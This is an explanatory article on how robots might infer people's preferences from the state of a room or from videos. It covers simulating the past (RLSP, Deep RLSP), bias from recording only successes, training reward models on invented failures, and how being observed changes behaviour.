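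RLSP also has to assume how long Alice was active. If the assumed time is too short, almost any purpose could explain the one or two actions she had time for. If it is too long, the effect depends on the preference being inferred. A vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that somebody protected it, so RLSP still inferred correctly what the robot should not do. But if Alice had a hundred chances to pick an apple and took only two, the best estimate of θ is about −3.9, as though she disliked collecting them. In the battery example, the train could still be running only if Alice waited until the 98th of 100 steps to put the battery in, which doesn't fit any sensible preference.

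When the assumed time was wrong, performance in these worlds was no worse than with the stated reward alone. Shah and colleagues are cautious about whether this would hold elsewhere, because people make plans that last for months and a robot may see the results of only part of one. RLSP also treats the state the robot finds as the end of Alice's activity, so if the robot arrives when she has painted half a wall, it could infer that she likes half-painted walls.

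### Conditions that nobody chose

People value many things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which everybody needs but nobody put there. RLSP infers people's preferences only from the effects of their actions, so it would not infer that they want oxygen. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots and a potentially serious one for more capable systems. Smaller cases also occur at home. Someone may love the evening light in a room without ever having done anything to get it, so a robot could not learn from the arrangement of the furniture that it shouldn't move a wardrobe in front of the window.

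The opposite error is to treat everything in a room as wanted. A room may be messy because its occupant is too busy to clean it. If they ask a robot to tidy up, the inferred weights will conflict with the request. This conflict is common, because people usually ask a robot to change something, while the inferred weights usually favour leaving things alone. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot ask the person in such cases. They also suggest separating what somebody was doing, such as going to the black door, from what they wanted to keep unchanged, such as the vase. Other people probably share the second kind of preference, so a learner might separate the two by looking at what several people with different tasks all leave intact.

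Most homes also have more than one occupant. If one person would like the heating at 17°C and another at 21°C, the thermostat may be set to 19°C, and a model that assumes a single occupant would yield a preference for 19°C, which neither person has. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges this problem and says that solving it will probably require new algorithms.

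### Simulating the past with neural networks

Lindner and colleagues extended RLSP to worlds with too many states to enumerate. Lindner and Shah's (2021) article about the work, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, gives the example of a house of cards. Someone who walks into a room and sees one will move carefully, because cards don't stack themselves and whoever stacked them must have cared about the result.

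Their method, Deep RLSP, samples a few likely histories instead of adding them all up. One network looks at a state and guesses the action that led to it, and a second guesses the state before that action. By alternating between them, the algorithm works backwards from the observed state. It then takes the earliest state it has reached and simulates forwards from there, using the behaviour that its current reward would produce. The weights change in proportion to the difference between the two:

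$$\Delta\theta \propto \text{average features going backwards} - \text{average features going forwards}$$

Suppose the current weights favour breaking the vase. The backward histories contain an intact vase, because they have to end with one, and the forward simulations contain a broken one. The update therefore increases the weight on an intact vase.

A third network supplies the features by learning to turn each state into 30 numbers and rebuild the state from them. Lindner and colleagues trained it separately because a single state contains too little information to determine which features matter. A network that learned everything at once could reward only the exact observed state.

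They tested the method on simulated robots. For each task, they trained a robot on the true reward function and gave Deep RLSP one or more states from its behaviour, but not the reward. For pole balancing, they also gave it recordings of an expert, because under random actions the pole fell too quickly for the backward network to learn what a balanced pole looks like. They compared Deep RLSP with a method they call AverageFeatures, which rewards the robot for being in a state like the one observed, much like treating the last frame of a video as the goal. They also compared it with GAIL, an established imitation method, which was given the robot's action and the state that followed as well. The table shows average scores over three runs when each method had a single example.

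| Task | Robot trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemble the observed state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards (cheetah) | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards (cheetah) | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful on all four tasks, but the simple resemblance rule did better on three of them. The average for pole balancing has a standard error of 299, which implies that one run did well and the other two failed almost at once. Each state included the positions of the robot's joints and also their speeds, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. A robot that matches a state with a high forward speed is presumably running forwards, so these tasks required little reasoning about the past.

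Reconstructing the past mattered more when the goal was less obvious. In the battery world, the resemblance rule inferred that the robot should not use up batteries, while Deep RLSP kept the train running. Lindner and colleagues supplied the features by hand for this test. They also tried to recover two skills that another program had generated for the cheetah robot. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg while moving slowly forwards, although the robot sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. The resemblance rule did not produce anything similar. Jumping was harder to recover. One state led to erratic hops, ten led to slightly bigger jumps, and fifty led to a fairly close match. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a cheetah in mid-air could be doing many things, while one that is nearly still on one leg is probably there on purpose. They judged these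 skills by watching videos because a numerical comparison was inconclusive.

The method has two limitations that matter for a real home. It looked back at most ten steps, because errors in the backward guesses accumulate, and looking back 30 steps gave worse results. Building a house of cards takes far more than ten steps. Also, when the researchers trained new robots on the learned rewards for longer, the robots performed the two skills worse. As with the robot that folded its arm and spun, a reward that works as a rough guide can fail once a robot optimises it thoroughly.

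### Little follow-up since 2021

Few researchers seem to have developed this method further, and recent work on side effects tends to use other approaches. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing at that step. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has robots learn about side effects by asking people.

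The closest later work is a cognitive science paper, *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023), on how people guess someone's goal from a single snapshot. Like Deep RLSP, its algorithm works backwards from the observed state, using techniques from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light back from the camera. It assumes that the snapshot could come from any point on a person's path, not only the end, so the chance of catching a particular step is one in four on a four-step path and one in ten on a ten-step path. Allowing for unfinished paths could help with the half-painted wall, although the algorithm chooses from a list of possible goals that the researchers supply. It needs about 10 sampled paths per goal, while an earlier model needed more than 300,000. Its guesses correlate well with people's, but as with the animated aliens, this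 doesn't establish that the guesses are right about real people.

### A room compared with a clip

A video of Alice would settle some questions that the state of the room leaves open. It would show whether her route went anywhere near the vase, so the robot wouldn't have to guess. If it showed her waiting until the train slowed down before she fetched a battery, that would suggest that she cared about the train, since someone who just wanted to get rid of batteries would have no reason to wait. A video could also reveal preferences that leave no trace in the room, such as a preference for stacking plates quietly at midnight.

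Longer recordings generally make goals easier to identify. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best of four models identified an agent's goal 14% of the time after seeing a tenth of its path and 59% of the time after nine-tenths, but 56% after the whole path. Even a complete recording covers only one occasion, so *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives a learner several demonstrations. Each may contain several regularities, and no single demonstration determines which preference is relevant to a new request, such as preparing an apple.

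A lived-in room contains evidence from many occasions, and the arithmetic is the same as for the trips round the rug. If an indifferent person would knock the vase over on one day in ten, a clip of one day in which the vase survives raises the probability that the resident cares about it only from 50% to 53%, while 30 days of survival raise it to 96%. Rooms also contain precautions that recordings rarely show in use. A latch on a low cupboard is good evidence that someone wants to keep a small child out, though a camera might run for weeks without recording a child trying the door.

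A video of someone making tea records both their actions and the state of the kitchen, so the two kinds of evidence can be combined. The first frame shows the result of everything the household did before the recording started. A learner that treats only the last frame as the goal misses the most useful part of comparing the two frames, which is what the person could have changed but chose to leave alone.

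The calculation about the vase assumes that the learner knows how long it has been there, which a photograph doesn't show. The occupants may have bought the vase yesterday, or they may have broken three vases in that spot and replaced each one. In either case, they apparently want a vase there. A robot that has to cross the same floor would benefit from knowing about the broken vases, but the photograph won't show them if someone has swept up the pieces.

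## What is lost when only successes are recorded?

People film, keep or publish only some of their attempts, usually the successes. This selection can mislead a learner about what people want, even when every clip is genuine.

Suppose 200 cooks film themselves turning a pancake. Half use a spatula, which works 90% of the time, and half toss the pancake, which works 30% of the time. The cooks who succeed publish their clips, and the others delete theirs.

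| | Spatula | Toss |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks who tried it | 100 | 100 |
| Published clips | 90 | 30 |
| Share of all attempts | 50% | 50% |
| Share of published clips | 75% | 25% |
| True success rate | 90% | 30% |
| Success rate in published clips | 100% | 100% |

In a record of only successes, a quarter of the cooks appear to have chosen tossing, though half of all the cooks tried it, and both methods seem to work every time.

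### Why the cooks seem to dislike tossing

Suppose a good pancake is worth 10 to each cook and a ruined one is worth 0. A pancake flipped with a spatula is then worth 9 on average, and a tossed one 3. If the cooks know these odds and still toss half the time, the Boltzmann model implies that they value the two methods equally, so the fun of tossing must be worth 6. A learner with only the published clips sees both methods always work, with the spatula appearing three times as often. With β = 1, it infers that tossing is worth 1.1 less than using a spatula (the natural logarithm of 90/30). It concludes that cooks slightly dislike tossing, although they like it enough to ruin 70 pancakes in every 100 tosses.

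This is another identification problem, since more published clips would show the same split. A learner that knew the success rates could undo the selection by dividing 90 by 0.9 and 30 by 0.3, which gives 100 cooks for each method. But it can't calculate those rates from the published clips alone. The learner also misjudges how much risk people accept, so a robot might toss a pancake for someone who would never take a 70% chance of losing it.

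Selection also affects what people seem to avoid. If tossing worked only once in a hundred tries, one of the 91 published clips would show a toss, and ten clips picked at random would include no toss about 90% of the time. A learner looking for constraints might infer that something forbids tossing, though half the cooks did it. If it has never seen a pancake fall, it could also mistake a precaution for a habit, such as moving the pan over the counter before tossing in case the pancake drops.

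The error depends on how people choose which attempts to publish. Suppose 100 cooks toss their pancakes and 100 use a spatula, and each keeps trying until one pancake lands, then publishes only that attempt. The clips will correctly show an even split between the two methods, but they won't show that tossers needed 3.3 attempts on average and spatula users 1.1. Continuing after several ruined pancakes is good evidence that a cook wants to toss them, unless the cook's goal is to make a good video.

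### Reward models that have never seen a failure

Robot researchers also select for successes. Tian and colleagues explain that collecting failures takes time and can damage hardware, and that teams who train robots by imitation filter out the failures they do have. Autonomous driving companies keep most of their data on safety-critical failures private.

A progress reward trained only on videos of successes has no examples that should score low near the end. As Verghese and Atkeson warned, it may then reward an attempt that looks right but fails.

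Some researchers would rather have the model estimate its own uncertainty than collect failures. Tian and colleagues reply that these estimates are very hard to calibrate on successes alone, because without failures in the data, nobody can count how many the model wrongly approves.

### Playing successes backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) turn successful videos into simulated failures by playing each video up to a random frame, then backwards for a random number of frames. A clip of a robot grasping a cup then seems to show the robot grasping the cup and dropping it. If the original has 100 frames and the reversal starts at frame 60 and lasts 20 frames, the network learns to raise its score to 0.60 and then lower it to 0.40. It also learns to score every frame 0 when a video does not match the instruction.

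Two tests used simulated tasks that the network had not seen in training. One measured how well the network's scores rose with time in successful videos. The other measured how well it ranked failures, near misses and successes, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Version of the network | Scores rise with time in successes | Ranks failures, near misses and successes |
|---|---|---|
| With rewound videos | 0.79 | 0.82 |
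| Without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With rewound videos and every frame's position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Rewinding clearly helped with the failures. The last row shows why researchers need failures for testing as well as training. Marking every frame's position improved results on successful videos but worsened the ranking, probably because the network learned to raise its score whatever the picture showed. A researcher who tested only on successes would have chosen this worse version.

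Robots also learned new tasks better with these scores. On eight simulated tasks they reached 79% success, about twice the rate of the best competing method. On a real two-armed robot, about an hour of practice on each of five tasks raised average success from 12% to 68%, compared with a rise from 8% to 10% for the competing method. These experiments compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of rewinding. The robot also received a bonus each time a person signalled success.

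A reversed clip of someone making tea shows water rising from the mug into the kettle. Zhang and colleagues argue that such impossible sequences do no harm because the network never receives them in use. A more serious problem is that real failures don't look like reversed successes. For example, a dropped cup falls while the hand stays where it was. Tian and colleagues trained ReWiND's network on a large collection of robot demonstrations. When they showed it a robot spilling nuts beside a plate, its score kept rising.

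### Causing failures and comparing attempts

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to make a simulated robot fail as it reaches for an object, grasps it, lifts it, moves it and puts it down. The program disrupts one of these stages. For example, it may shift the grasp so that the gripper closes on air, or twist the arm so that the object falls. Each attempt gets a score that climbs until the failure and then decays, and nobody has to label the video. The program discards attempts that did not fail as planned, such as a shifted grasp that caught the object anyway.

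Training on failures reduced the network's average error from 0.131 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best competing method had an error of 0.230, but the test used the same kind of progress scores that the network was trained on. On a real robot, adding the network's scores to an existing training method raised the success rate from 6 out of 10 to 8 out of 10 at stacking cups, and from 4 out of 10 to 7 out of 10 at putting a ball in a basket. With so few attempts, these gains are only suggestive.

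Real failures are harder to score moment by moment, as with the cup that slipped back onto the table. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to predict which of two attempts at a task is better. A success counts as better than a failure, so nobody has to score the failure. The network still learns moment-by-moment progress from successful videos, and its comparisons also include rewound videos and videos of the wrong task. Every video is cut to eight frames so that the network can't judge it by its length.

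Robometer's training data include more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. It was 32% better than earlier models at separating successes from poorer attempts. But comparing a success with a failure doesn't show how bad the failure was, or which of two failures a person would mind more.

### Mistakes on the way to success

For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles and marked the frames where something went wrong. The proportion with mistakes depended heavily on who controlled the robot.

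| Task and control | Recordings | With a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, expert operators | 1,953 | 18 (0.9%) |
| Bottles, expert operators | 959 | 66 (6.9%) |
| Bottles, robot acting alone with human corrections | 244 | 179 (73.4%) |

Footage of experts contains few failures, even if nobody deletes any. A collection of recordings that all end in success also cannot show when someone would give up.

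To train a network on these recordings, Wang and colleagues need a progress score for each mistake. In their rule, the score falls as fast as it had been rising, for as long as the mistake lasts, and never drops below zero. If progress stands at 0.40 and has been rising by 0.004 a frame, a mistake of 50 frames brings it down to 0.20. A bottle slipping and a bottle cracking lower the score by the same amount if the two mistakes last equally long.

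The new network's average error on the bottles was 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.5 for SARM, an earlier system trained on the same scores. SARM was better at ordering the moments of an attempt correctly. The new network had a larger advantage on the parcels (1.1 points compared with 1.8), but only one of the 196 parcel test recordings contained a mistake.

### Why a wrong destination is harder to catch than a drop

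The survey by Liang and colleagues also tests how well reward models detect different errors, using 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude lowered their scores much more often than usual after drops and failed releases, but only slightly more often than usual after an object went to the wrong place. Specialised reward models did better on wrong destinations, but even Robometer, one of the two most responsive, detected at most half of them.

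To a model that judges progress, dropping a cup looks like a setback, but placing it neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the model checks the shelf against the instruction. Rewound videos teach a network to recognise lost progress, but they contain no examples of objects placed on the wrong shelf. The failures that Fang and colleagues created in their simulator include collisions, missed grasps and falls, but no careful placement in the wrong container.

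Ordinary video of people doesn't come with instructions to check their actions against. If someone absent-mindedly puts the milk away in a cupboard, that is a mistake only because they meant to put it in the fridge. A learner that doesn't already know where they keep the milk would conclude that it belongs in the cupboard. It might correct this if it later sees them open the fridge, look puzzled and move the milk, but an editor could easily cut that part.

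### Are invented failures enough?

The best evidence that invented failures help comes from *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of world models, which predict what will happen after a robot acts. The researchers altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and trained published models further on the results. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of failing action sequences that a model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to an average of 38%.

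These failures were more useful than the same number of failures from a robot acting on its own. The gap between the values the model gave to successful and failing actions was 0.124, compared with 0.014 for the robot's own failures. This is probably because each altered version starts from the same situation as a success, so the model can learn which change in the action caused the failure.

Xu and colleagues also warn against judging a model only by how rarely it approves failures. On another set of tasks, the retrained model approved only 2.5% of failing sequences because it predicted failure for nearly every sequence, including 99.4% of the successful ones.

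Invented failures can therefore teach a model what goes wrong when a robot moves badly, but not what a particular person would mind. If a simulator drops a plastic cup and a grandmother's china cup in the same way, a rule based on task progress gives both drops the same score. To learn that the china cup matters more, the model has to be told or to see how people react. Fang and colleagues' rule also lowers the score for shaky movement, which may bother one person and not another.

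Tian and colleagues tested how much human judgments help by giving GPT-5 examples of robot failures before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of typical failures, based on evaluators' comments, made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved the ranking of attempts by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the gain was about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for every moment.

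GPT-5 itself generated those scores. The researchers sampled ten sets of scores and kept those that ranked two attempts the way a human evaluator had. But the evaluators were judging a robot's attempts, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the people in ordinary videos wanted. Tian and colleagues argue that synthetic failures should complement real ones, and ask laboratories and companies to stop discarding the failures their robots already produce.

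### Keeping every attempt

If all 200 cooks published every attempt, a learner would see that half of them tossed the pancake and that 70% of the tosses failed. It would also see how the cooks responded to failure. One might laugh and pour more batter, while another might switch to a spatula or give up and make toast. These reactions are evidence of how much each cook minds a ruined pancake and how much they like tossing.

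A learner that treats the last frame of each unedited recording as the goal will mistake failures for goals. Of the 200 clips, 80 end with a ruined pancake, so the learner would conclude that 40% of the cooks wanted one. Deleting the failures reduces this error, which is a reasonable argument for doing so when the aim is only to learn the task. To learn from every attempt, the system needs some way to recognise a failure, such as a label, a model of the cook's skill, or footage of the cook trying again.

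Complete footage doesn't show what the cooks believed, either. If they wrongly thought that tosses work 80% of the time, they didn't realize how large a risk they were taking, and the fun of tossing needs to be worth only 1, not 6, to explain their choices.

Keeping failures in the record doesn't guarantee that rare accidents will appear. If a scald happens on average once in 1,000 uses of a kettle, 1,000 recordings will contain no scald 37% of the time. People also take the most care to avoid the accidents they fear most, which tends to make those accidents rarer. And people may act more cautiously if they know their failures will be kept. A cook may turn a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, for example.

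## How does being watched change what behaviour shows?

A cook who stops tossing pancakes because a camera is running is acting partly for whoever will watch the film. Suppose a clip shows someone washing their hands thoroughly after handling raw chicken. An audience may have influenced them in several ways. They may be conforming to what a hygiene inspector in the kitchen expects, presenting themselves to a guest as a careful cook, or teaching a child by scrubbing slowly so that the child notices. They may also wash their hands like this every day, whether or not anyone is watching.

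The sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) compares social life to theatre. People manage the impression they make where an audience can see them, and relax "backstage". In a Scottish island hotel that Goffman studied, kitchen staff reshaped half-used pats of butter so that they looked fresh in the dining room. Film of the dining room would suggest that the staff wanted guests to have fresh butter, while film of the kitchen would suggest that they wanted to save butter without the guests noticing.

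Conforming and self-presentation often look alike, but they can conflict. A teenager may leave the plates in the sink to seem carefree in front of friends, then conform by washing them when a parent comes in. Both behaviours can hide what the teenager would do alone. Teaching, by contrast, usually makes a goal easier to see.

### Hand-washing with and without an auditor

Hospitals are a good place to measure the effect of being watched because they already monitor hand-washing. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) reports a study that electronically recorded every use of soap or alcohol rub in two units of a Canadian hospital for eight months. The system also tracked the hospital's hygiene auditors, so the researchers could compare the use of dispensers within an auditor's sight with the use of others.

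| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Just before the auditor arrived (1–5 minutes) | 1.50 |
| Out of sight of the auditor, at the same time | 1.48 |
| Same dispensers, the week before | 1.07 |

These comparisons make it unlikely that auditors simply chose busy times or busy corridors. Use did not change significantly inside patient rooms, where auditors usually didn't go. According to Infection Control Today's *Healthcare Worker Hand Hygiene Rates Increase Three-fold When Auditors are Visible*, the 60 staff had volunteered for a study of the electronic system and knew it was collecting data. They still washed their hands far less often when no auditor was there, so a visible person mattered more than a sensor. However, the study covered only 12 audits, and it counted dispenser uses but not how often staff should have cleaned their hands.

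*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* compares how often staff in a São Paulo intensive care unit cleaned their hands with and without an observer present. Human observers recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 64.7% of 484 occasions when they should have. When no observer was present, an electronic system recorded that they did so on 40.3% of 26,421 occasions. A review of nine studies, *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, found that the effect of being observed ranged from −6.9% to 65.3%.

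The Hawthorne effect is named after a factory near Chicago, where output rose between 1924 and 1933 among workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) found 19 studies designed to measure how research changes participants' behaviour. In the eight that tested the effect of being observed or knowing that one is being studied, the odds of the behaviour rose by 21% on average, which would take something people do half the time to about 55%. In the five randomised trials they could combine, the average rise was only 6%, and the uncertainty range included no effect. They conclude that people do react to being studied, but that the size of the reaction depends so much on the task and setting that there is probably no single Hawthorne effect.

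### Cameras and pictures of eyes

Cameras seem to change behaviour less than human observers do. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies that asked people whether a camera had changed how they acted, and 15% said it had. The studies disagreed widely, and people may not notice or admit such changes. Only six of the 28 studies in the full review used an objective measure, and their results were mixed. In six studies, people became more comfortable or reacted less as they spent longer on camera.

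Herath and colleagues also note that people react most when they know what the researchers are looking for. This may partly explain why the corridor effect was so large, since everyone in a hospital knows what a hygiene auditor wants to see. Someone making tea doesn't know which mug a viewer would prefer, so a shelf camera probably has little effect on that choice, though it is more likely to affect whether they wipe the counter.

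Some psychologists have proposed that even a picture of eyes makes people behave better. In a well-known study, people paid more for tea and coffee at a university honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes that study but reports no such effect on donations to charity. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* tested 355 people in a game where one player decides how much money to give another, and pictures of eyes again made no difference. More surprisingly, people in a public version of the game felt more observed but did not give more.

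There is better evidence that being watched discourages bad behaviour than that it encourages generosity. *Big brother* cites a meta-analysis in which pictures of eyes and similar images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%, and cameras by 16%. If this pattern holds, a recording may be more misleading about what people avoid doing on camera than about their generosity.

### Separating private wishes from the audience

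We can write the value of an action $a$ to a person as

$$U(a) = v(a) + w\,u(a)$$

Here $v(a)$ is what the action is worth to the person when nobody is watching, $u(a)$ is how much it pleases the audience, and $w$ is how much the person cares about pleasing that audience.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 wipes the kitchen counter on 90 evenings out of 100 when their housemate is in the room. By the same arithmetic as for the person who chose tea over coffee, wiping must then be worth 2.2 more to them than not wiping. We cannot tell from footage of these evenings how much of the 2.2 comes from wanting a clean counter and how much from the housemate's presence, because all three people in this table would wipe the counter equally often with the housemate in the room.

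| Private value of wiping | Value from the housemate | Wipes with housemate | Wipes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.41 | 1.79 | 90% | 60% |
| −1.00 | 3.20 | 90% | 27% |

The people in the table behave differently from one another only when they are alone. If the learner also has footage of 100 evenings without the housemate, and the person wipes the counter on 60 of them, the private value is 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40) and the housemate accounts for the other 1.79.

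The learner can work out the private value without seeing the person alone. Suppose the person wipes the counter on only 20 evenings out of 100 when a friend who finds tidiness dull is visiting. The total value of wiping is then −1.39. If the learner knows that the friend discourages wiping exactly as strongly as the housemate encourages it, averaging 2.20 and −1.39 cancels the two influences and gives the private value of 0.41 again.

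Both calculations rely on assumptions that the footage cannot confirm:

- The counter is equally dirty in both settings, and a clean one is equally useful.
- The person doesn't choose their company according to whether they feel like cleaning.
- The learner knows how the two audiences compare, or that one of them is absent.
- β is the same in both settings.

A camera makes the third condition hard to meet, because a person who knows about it is never quite alone. If the camera matters a quarter as much to the person as the housemate does, the same figures, 90 and 60 evenings out of 100, imply that the housemate adds 2.39 and that the private value of wiping is −0.19. With neither the housemate nor the camera there, the person would wipe the counter only 45% of the time. This small change in the assumption turns the inferred mild liking for a clean counter into a mild dislike of cleaning it.

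The last condition is also doubtful, because people may take more care when someone is watching. If the housemate's presence raised β from 1 to 5.4, a person with a private value of 0.41 would wipe the counter 90% of the time even if they didn't care what the housemate thought.

Extra care alone would not explain the figures from São Paulo. On the same model, staff who clean their hands 40.3% of the time when unobserved have a slight preference against doing so (−0.39). Choosing more carefully would make them clean their hands even less often, but with observers present the rate rose above half. The difference implies that being observed added about 1.0 to the value staff placed on cleaning their hands. This estimate is rough because the electronic system ran day and night, and the situations it recorded may have differed from those the observers saw.

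### Acting so that someone can learn

When an audience is watching to learn, how useful an action is to them can be evidence of the person's goal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who is only trying to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route if walking on the grass is allowed, and takes the pavement if it isn't.

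Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that walking on the grass is allowed. If it sees an ordinary walker take the pavement, it should lower that probability to one in three. If it sees the walker take the grass, it can be certain that the grass is allowed. Somebody who wants to teach the robot this will therefore walk on the grass.

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), turned this idea into a model. A teacher imagines what an observer would infer from each possible path $j$, and prefers paths that lead the observer to the true reward function $R$:

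$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher picks the most informative path. In the grass example, the observer would assign the truth a probability of 1 after seeing the grass route and 1/3 after seeing the pavement route. The teacher therefore takes the grass 75% of the time when α = 1 and about 99% of the time when α = 4.

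Ho and colleagues tested the model with people moving around grids on a screen. In the first experiment, 59 people headed for one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their path. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took a path that clearly ruled out the other goals. People whose bonus depended on a partner did so on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for those whose bonus depended on reaching the goal.

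In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. They knew which colours were safe and which lost them two points per step. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. People who were showing wandered through the safe colours and sometimes went round in circles on them. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm that made no allowance for teaching still learned the true reward function better from the people who were showing.

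This was easier in the experiment than it would be in a kitchen. Walking in circles on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the two groups earned about the same number of points, whereas a cook who repeats a step loses time and perhaps ingredients. Ho and colleagues also prevented the algorithm from giving any tile colour a positive value. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that people who circled on cyan tiles liked them. In the same way, if someone teaching a child to make tea stirs the cup four times to show how, a learner that treats this as ordinary tea-making might infer that the teacher likes stirring.

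### When the learner misjudges the demonstrator

A learner can mistake a teacher's demonstration for ordinary behaviour, or ordinary behaviour for teaching. In the grass example, if a teacher takes the pavement because the grass is forbidden, a learner that mistakes the teacher for an ordinary walker will still see a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. The opposite mistake is worse, because a learner that assumes it is watching a teacher will treat a walk on the pavement as proof that the grass is forbidden, although an ordinary walker takes the pavement half the time when the grass is allowed.

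Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds whenever the person and the learner want the same result. Their argument compares four combinations, from best to worst:

1. A teacher and a learner that expects teaching.
2. A teacher and a learner that expects ordinary behaviour.
3. An ordinary demonstrator and a learner that expects ordinary behaviour.
4. An ordinary demonstrator and a learner that expects teaching.

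Combination 1 is at least as good as 2 because its learner responds in the best possible way to a teacher. Combination 2 is at least as good as 3 because both have the same learner, and a teacher's demonstrations help that learner at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. Combination 3 is at least as good as 4 because its learner responds in the best possible way to ordinary behaviour.

Milli and Dragan then tested this on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment. As predicted, a learner did worse when it expected teaching from ordinary demonstrators than when it expected ordinary behaviour from teachers. But even with people who were trying to teach, the learner that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though not significantly. Part of the reason may be that not all of these people taught in the way the model assumes. The teaching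 model described only 70.0% of the teaching group better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, which explains some but not all of its poor performance with real people.

A learner might try to recognise teaching from the way people move. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on special meaning when the actor and observer both understand that the actor is trying to convey something. But someone showing off to guests may also pause and exaggerate. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover that case, because a person trying to impress others may not want them to learn the truth.

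### People paid to film their chores

Companies now pay people to record themselves doing chores as training data for robots. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that one company, Micro1, has about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries, who send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that another, Shift, pays more than 35,000 people in 15 countries. The practice is still spreading. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women across India recording domestic work to train robots.

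The people in these videos know they are being watched, and they are paid for the footage. Micro1 gives contributors filming instructions and a list of tasks, and expects at least ten hours of video a week. If somebody's ordinary chores take six hours, the company is paying for four hours of extra chores. A learner that ignored the payment would conclude that they care a great deal about clean floors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026), Salvador Arciga, who earns $80 for two hours of footage, says, "I need to do chores anyway." His footage probably shows that he wants clean dishes, but perhaps not that he wanted to wash them that afternoon.

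Some of the footage is further from ordinary life. The newspaper Dawn describes a studio run by the data company Objectways, where people do household tasks in fake furnished apartments and the company changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours to add variety. Nobody lives there, so nobody benefits when a table is wiped clean. The recordings can still show a robot how to hold a cloth, but they contain very little evidence of what the person holding it wants.

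Other companies try to avoid this. Jacobs reports in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* that the start-up Sunain values spontaneous behaviour, such as leaving the stove to turn off a running tap. That is better evidence of someone's priorities than a task from a list, because the person had to decide which of two things mattered more at that moment. The WAGIBench researchers discarded such footage when they removed anything off-script.

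In Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), traders wear cameras during their normal working day. A tailor who has to finish a customer's order has less room to act for the camera than someone in a studio. Sushmitha, the tailor in the report, had worn hers for six or seven days, perhaps long enough to stop thinking about it. She also knew that robots might one day do her job, and said that this "doesn't feel okay". Her recordings would show how she sews but not her objection to their purpose.

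Micro1 also tells contributors to record anything they would want a robot to do for them. This instruction is useful evidence about preferences, because someone who loves kneading dough has a reason to leave it out. The chores contributors do record are more likely to be ones they want done but would gladly stop doing themselves. The video alone doesn't show this, and a learner without the instruction could infer from hours of scrubbing that the person enjoys it.

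Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the same people do their chores with and without the camera. Research on cameras in general suggests that most movements would change little, but many participants in those studies had no money at stake. Contributors also know that companies reject footage. Objectways' founder told Yang that only about half of what his contractors submit is usable. People instructed to keep their hands in view will also look at their hands more than they normally would, which makes their gaze a weaker clue to what they are thinking about.

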